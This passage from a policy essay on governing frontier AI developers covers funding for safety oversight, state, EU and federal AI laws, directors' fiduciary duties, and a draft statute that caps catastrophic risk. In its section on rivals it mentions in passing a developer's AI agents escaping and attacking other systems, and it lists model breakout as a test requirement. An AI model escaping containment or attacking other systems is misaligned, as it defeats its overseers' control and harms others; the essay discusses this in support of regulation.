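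| Industry fund | A levy, or a bill after someone else's disaster | Depends on who runs it | $80 billion in the example |

A developer could combine these. Insurance would pay for small accidents, the escrow and the catastrophe bond would cover the next $35 billion, and the industry fund would add up to $80 billion more. Together they would provide about $115 billion, less than an eighth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster. But that would fully cover an accident the size of the Camp Fire, which is far more likely and would still exceed the insurance AI companies have now.

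Oversight needs much less money. An endowment of $2.5 billion earning 4 per cent would produce $100 million a year, enough for a mission-controlling body to hire its own engineers, lawyers and outside testers. The endowment would equal 1.25 per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. If the foundation put this sum in a separate trust for its Safety and Security Committee, the committee would no longer depend on the PBC for staff, and the money would still be there if OpenAI's share price collapsed.

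## Should the law impose the duty on every frontier developer?

The OpenAI Foundation could endow its safety committee, but no law requires it to, or requires its competitors to have such a committee. Any developer that now puts safety first does so by choice. The frontier AI laws passed so far bind developers as companies and barely mention their directors. There is a good case for a law that goes further, but it should be narrow, because a general duty to put humanity first would be much easier to evade. A public authority would set a maximum level of risk, and directors would be accountable for keeping their company's risk below it.

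### What current law asks of boards

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the company for each violation. The only provision that involves directors requires these developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who has received such a report can't later claim that nobody told the board, which would help a shareholder bringing a *Caremark* claim.

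New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The legislature's original bill would also have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. That ban was the closest any of these states came to a fixed limit. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as the states' flagship AI laws. SB 315 also regulates developers and appears to leave enforcement to state officials.

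The European Union's AI Act requires the company behind a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and restrict or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice under which companies should make someone responsible for overseeing systemic risk. The code suggests a board committee.

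The White House accord of September 2026 contains the most demanding commitments for boards but has the least legal force. According to the Associated Press, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though a company that falsely said it complied could face a claim that it misled the public.

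| Rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What it asks of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The company | Attorney general | To receive employees' reports every quarter |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The company | Attorney general, with a state oversight office | No duty to rank safety above profit |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The company | State officials, it appears | No duty to rank safety above profit |
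| EU AI Act | The company | European Commission | A committee is suggested in the voluntary code |
| White House accord | Nobody, legally | Nobody | A committee |

A developer could obey all of these rules while its directors put revenue first in every close case. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause without breaking that law.

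### Which government could write the duty

California can't easily decide whose interests the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic must serve, although both companies have their headquarters there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs the relations between the company, its directors and its shareholders. Without this rule, a board might owe different duties in every state where the company has shareholders.

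*VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005) shows how firmly Delaware's judges hold to this. Examen was a Delaware company that did most of its business in California. VantagePoint, an investment fund, owned about 83 per cent of Examen's preferred shares and wanted to block a merger. Because Examen had close ties to California, a statute there would have let the preferred shareholders veto the merger in a separate vote, but Delaware law gave them no such vote. The Delaware Supreme Court applied only Delaware law, so VantagePoint lost. By its terms, the California statute also applies the state's standard of care to the directors of such companies, but it exempts companies listed on a major exchange, as Anthropic now is.

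California has since tried to regulate who sits on boards. A 2018 law required listed companies with headquarters in the state to have at least one woman on the board, wherever they were incorporated, and a 2020 law required directors from under-represented groups. Judges in Los Angeles struck down both laws in 2022 because the laws classified people by sex, race or sexual orientation, which violated the state constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. Those rulings don't settle whether California could require every developer based there to put an AI safety expert on its board, which would not classify anyone that way. A Delaware company would still argue that its board's membership is an internal affair.

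A state law can easily fail to cover the developers it is meant to regulate, as a proposed California ballot initiative shows. The summary in the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a seven-member commission to regulate AI companies incorporated as public benefit corporations or nonprofits "under California law". On that wording, the commission would have had no power over OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are Delaware companies.

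A California law would be easier to defend in court if it regulated what a company does. The state could forbid a developer to release a model there until its board certified that the model met a safety standard, and penalise the company for releasing it without a certificate or with a false one. Directors would owe their duties to the same people as before, but they would have to sign off on the safety of each model.

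Delaware could change the duty itself with a short amendment to its corporate code, which would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. But a company that disliked the amendment could reincorporate in Nevada or Texas, as TripAdvisor's case showed. Delaware depends heavily on incorporation fees, so it has little reason to be the only state with a strict rule.

Congress can bind companies wherever they are incorporated, and it has regulated their boards before. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, it required listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors. After the 2008 financial crisis, it required large banking groups to have a risk committee with at least one expert in managing risk. The federal pensions law, ERISA, goes furthest, because it imposes a duty of loyalty that no company can waive.

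None of the bills in Congress described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would create a duty for directors. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report incidents and undergo audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Another planned bill would make it a crime for an AI company's employees to deploy an unauthorised system or disable safeguards. This would cover the chief executive but perhaps not outside directors, who are not employees. A draft Senate bill would place a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Such a duty would make the firm liable for carelessness, but it wouldn't change whose interests the directors serve.

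Federal law could also prevent states from acting. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A Delaware amendment on directors' duties falls outside all three and would probably survive, but a California rule that made the board rely on an outside audit might not. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are stricter. Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,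 2026) relays a report that the bill's Republican co-author has not accepted Trahan's changes. Any law would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The argument from banking

The most developed case for a public duty comes from scholars of the 2008 crisis, who were asking why banks had taken risks that ruined people who never dealt with them. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, set out his answer in *Misalignment* (2016). His argument has four steps:

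1. Some firms are so important that their failure would harm the whole economy.
2. Much of that harm would fall on the public, so a risk can be worth taking for investors and still be a bad bet for society.
3. Most reforms try to make managers more faithful to investors, which doesn't help when investors themselves gain from the risk.
4. Managers of these firms should therefore owe a "public governance duty" to take the public's interests into account as well.

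The first three steps apply quite well to AI. In the example of the delayed release, an immediate release gained investors $410 million and caused outsiders $810 million in expected harm. A board perfectly loyal to its investors would still release the model immediately. The main difference is that economists could study how many past banking crises spread, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. A legislator who thinks the risk is remote will reject the first step, on which the rest of the argument depends.

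The fourth step is the weak point. A duty to take the public into account requires a board to balance the public's interests against others, and the board could justify almost any result that way. Schwarcz's argument shows why directors shouldn't ignore the public, but they need a more definite instruction.

John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon reach a similar conclusion without relying on shareholders' generosity. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014) points out that most shares in large companies belong to diversified investors. If one bank's collapse drags down the whole market, these investors lose far more on their other holdings than they gained from that bank's risk-taking. Directors who maximise the bank's own share price therefore fail most of its shareholders, but the business judgment rule protects them. Armour and Gordon propose making directors and officers of such firms liable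 for this kind of risk-taking.

In the delay example, a fund that owns 1 per cent of every company, including the developer, gains $4.1 million from an immediate release. It loses 1 per cent of whatever part of the $810 million falls on the other companies, so it prefers the delay only if they bear more than about 51 per cent of the total. That might be true of a cyberattack that shut down thousands of businesses, but not of a disaster that mainly killed people who own no shares, even though the disaster would be worse. The theory also needs a new statute, because the court in *McRitchie* rejected similar reasoning under Delaware law.

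### What scholars of AI companies propose

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts on AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the board, require regular audits and hold managers accountable for the results. The proposal is modeled on the audit committee that listed companies must have.

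The proposal is easy to check, since anyone can count three people and read their CVs. But Fan and Nguyen leave the directors' duty unchanged. They describe the committee as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", so its members would face the same limit as any other directors when a precaution costs shareholders more than it returns. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so the law would change more at a developer that has none. Five developers would also need fifteen independent experts, and many of the people best qualified to judge a frontier model work for one of the companies or own shares in it.

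Weiss doubts that regulators should make structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's compulsory. He argues that a required structure must change decisions without destroying more value than it protects, and he thinks the existing models struggle to meet either condition. Outsiders who care about safety may know less about the technology than the founders they oversee, so they can make worse decisions despite their better motives. Caps on profit can also backfire. Investors whose gains are capped have less reason to give up money now for a larger return later, which is often what waiting for more safety work requires. Big technology companies may not mind a cap, since they also profit from selling computing power to the developer or getting early access to its models.

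These are good reasons not to copy one company's structure into law. They are weaker reasons against imposing a duty on a company's existing directors, because such a duty doesn't give outsiders control or cap anyone's profit. Weiss also points to the discretion that ordinary directors already have, but that discretion doesn't help the public when a board doesn't want to use it.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" despite their different legal forms. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI's committee twice asked for a delay and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But she is right that legal structure alone has not forced such choices. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, puts more hope in shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure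 rules of securities law, both of which come with a stock market listing. Securities law is the more promising of the two, because a listed developer that misdescribes its safety work can owe money to investors. But it requires honesty about risks rather than caution, so a company that openly told investors it would release risky models would have complied.

### Two masters

The oldest objection to any duty of this kind is that managers who must serve two groups are accountable to neither. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita developed this objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), arguing that directors have little incentive to protect outsiders because shareholders elect them and much of their pay is in shares. A duty to consider everyone would therefore do little for outsiders and would give directors an excuse for poor results. Legislators might also delay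 real regulation because the problem looked solved.

They have evidence for this. With Kobi Kastiel, they studied more than a hundred sales of companies to private equity buyers in states with constituency statutes, where directors were allowed to bargain for employees, customers and communities. The directors got higher prices for shareholders and often jobs or payments for executives, but hardly ever protection for anyone else. The MPower deal in *Drakes Landing*, which mostly benefited two lenders, is another reason for concern.

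The objection is very strong against a balancing duty but much weaker against a fixed limit. A director who must not approve a model above a stated level of risk cannot justify doing so by pointing to revenue. Below the limit, shareholders can hold the board to account as before. But Bebchuk and Tallarita's point about incentives still applies. Directors who own a lot of stock will look for ways to read the limit loosely, so someone other than a shareholder must be able to enforce it.

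### Whether judges could apply it

Judges avoid second-guessing business decisions, and a frontier model is harder to understand than a car factory. After a disaster, a judge choosing between rival experts will also be tempted to side with whoever predicted it.

Yet courts regularly decide technical questions about safety. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 case about tugboats without working radio receivers. Most tugs didn't carry them, but the court still found the owners at fault, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry legal weight, since a developer that ignored them would have trouble showing it had acted reasonably.

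A well-drafted duty would also leave judges much less to decide. If the law named an evaluator to assess how dangerous a model was, judges would only have to ask whether the directors had obtained the evaluation, what it found and whether they released the model anyway. A judge who can read an auditor's report can answer those questions. The evaluator and the regulator would handle the difficult technical questions. They would still get some cases wrong, but they would have the right expertise.

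### Rivals and investors

The competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge is a strong argument against a duty that one company adopts alone. It is also one of the best arguments for a law, since a company loses less by obeying a limit when every competitor faces the same one.

An American law would not bind developers abroad, and how much that matters depends on the danger. A developer's own agents might escape and attack other systems, as OpenAI's did, and each developer that waits removes one source of that risk even if a rival goes ahead. But if the danger is that criminals will use a model to design a weapon, a delay achieves little once somebody else has released an equally capable one. The law could therefore let the regulator adjust the limit for a particular misuse when an equivalent model is already freely available. The regulator should make that judgment because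 a developer would have an incentive to exaggerate what its rivals can do.

Congress also can't set the duties of a Chinese company's directors, but it can stop the company from selling a dangerous model in the United States. A duty on directors therefore needs a matching rule on products, or it will favour foreign firms.

Investors might also leave, as Weiss fears. Anthropic's record share sale suggests that they will accept a trust that elects most of the board, but a binding limit would cost them something. If a developer had a 1 in 5 chance each year of a delay costing $2 billion, the expected cost would be $400 million a year, or about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic would notice that cost, since it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, by the figures Lévesque quotes, but investors are unlikely to leave over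 it. They would be more afraid of a halt lasting years, and some would probably put their money elsewhere because of it. A legislature that thinks a long halt might one day be necessary has to accept that loss of investment.

### Regulation or liability instead

Perhaps the law should target the company instead of its directors. A regulator can set limits, inspect tests and stop a release regardless of what any director was thinking. Strict liability would make a developer pay for all the harm it caused, whether or not it was careless, which would give even a selfish board a reason to be careful.

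Strict liability works well for accidents that a developer can afford to pay for, but the judgment-proof problem weakens it for the largest ones. Legislators may also be tempted to give up liability in exchange for other safeguards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from claims over users' misuse of their models. Kierans and colleagues, by contrast, think AI developers should remain liable for harm caused by other people if they failed to secure their systems, as nuclear operators do if they failed to secure their plants. Ball's certifiers could adapt to new technology faster than a government agency, but the developers most in need of supervision have the least reason to volunteer.

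If legislators could have only one of the two, they should choose direct regulation. But the regulator's powers may be weaker than they sound. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power might not stop the release in the example, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, though far too high, is hardly "imminent". Wiblin, a critic of Anthropic, describes a leaked draft bill from the company with a still narrower power. The Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a federal court in Washington that there was an imminent risk. The court would owe the regulator no deference, and the order would lapse after 45 days.

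Directors can act before anyone has proved an emergency. They can also demand information that a regulator may not know exists, especially about models that a developer uses only inside the company. A duty on directors would therefore add to regulation, mostly by requiring somebody senior to ask for that information. Models now change almost weekly while the board remains after each update, which also supports Ball's argument for regulating companies rather than individual models.

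### A model duty

A short statute could put these points together:

1. Directors of a frontier developer, and of any company that controls one, must not approve or knowingly allow the training, internal use or release of a model whose risk of catastrophe is above the legal limit.
2. Before each of these decisions, they must obtain a written assessment from an evaluator whom the regulator has assigned.
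3. Below the limit, they may use their ordinary business judgment.
4. They owe this duty to the public. The regulator can enforce it in court, and a certified safety organisation can do so if the regulator fails to act within 14 days.
5. A director who breaks the duty must repay up to two years' pay, which neither the company nor an insurer may cover. For a deliberate breach, a court can also ban the director from the industry.
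6. No charter, contract or shareholder vote can remove the duty. The regulator may change the limit after publishing its reasons and allowing time for comment.

Each of the five features that decide whether a duty binds involves a choice:

| Feature | Choice in the draft | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A limit, not a ranking of interests | Directors know what they must not do | A badly chosen limit does harm in either direction |
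| Owed to | The public | The company can't forgive a breach | Directors answer to the company for some decisions and to the public for others |
| Enforcement | Regulator first, then a certified body | One inactive official can't block every case | Some weak lawsuits, and 14 days may be too long |
| Sanction | Pay and a ban, not full damages | Applies before any disaster and ruins nobody | Very rich directors will mind only the ban |
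| Change | Regulator can adjust the limit, but the company can't | The rule can keep up with the technology | Developers will lobby the regulator |

The limit itself does most of the work. In the example, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a delay would cut it to 1 in 10,000. Assume that the directors otherwise follow the profit rule:

| Limit | Delay costs $50 million | Delay costs $500 million | Delay costs $2 billion |
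|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Delay, because it pays | Release | Release |
| 1 in 5,000 | Must delay | Must delay | Must delay |
| 1 in 20,000 | Can't release even after the delay | Can't release even after the delay | Can't release even after the delay |

A limit of 1 in 500 changes nothing. A limit of 1 in 20,000 keeps the model off the market until someone finds a further improvement, which may never happen. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, the directors must delay once and may then release the model, so the rule avoids the endless delays that strict priority would require.

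Even that limit isn't clearly worth having if the company's figures are right. Compared with the profit rule, it makes society $400 million better off when the delay costs $500 million, but $1.1 billion worse off when the delay costs $2 billion. If these two cases are equally common, the limit does more harm than good. But if developers underestimate the risk and the true chance of disaster is 1 in 300, the delay is worth about $3.2 billion and the limit helps in both cases. On these numbers, the limit is worth having if there is more than about a 15 per cent chance that the company's estimate is wrong by that much. That is easy to believe, because the company makes the estimate itself and stands to gain a lot from a low one.

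The statute could also let the regulator grant an exemption when a delay would cost the public more than it would save. An exemption in the $2 billion case would save $1.1 billion if the 1 in 1,000 estimate were right but lose $1.2 billion if the true risk were 1 in 300. It would be worth granting only if the estimate were more than about 53 per cent likely to be right. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, and it should not count revenue that would merely move to a competitor as a cost to the public.

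Nobody can yet measure a 1 in 5,000 risk from a new kind of model. An evaluator might report a best estimate of 1 in 6,000 and a plausible range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50,000. Under a rule based on the best estimate, the directors may release the model, but under one based on the worst plausible figure, they must wait. A worst-case rule puts the burden of proof on the developer but could block nearly everything until the science improves. The regulator would have to turn the limit into testable requirements, such as whether a model can break out of a secure environment and whether its safeguards withstand a month of expert attack. Those requirements would go out of date quickly, but directors could follow them and a judge could tell whether they had.
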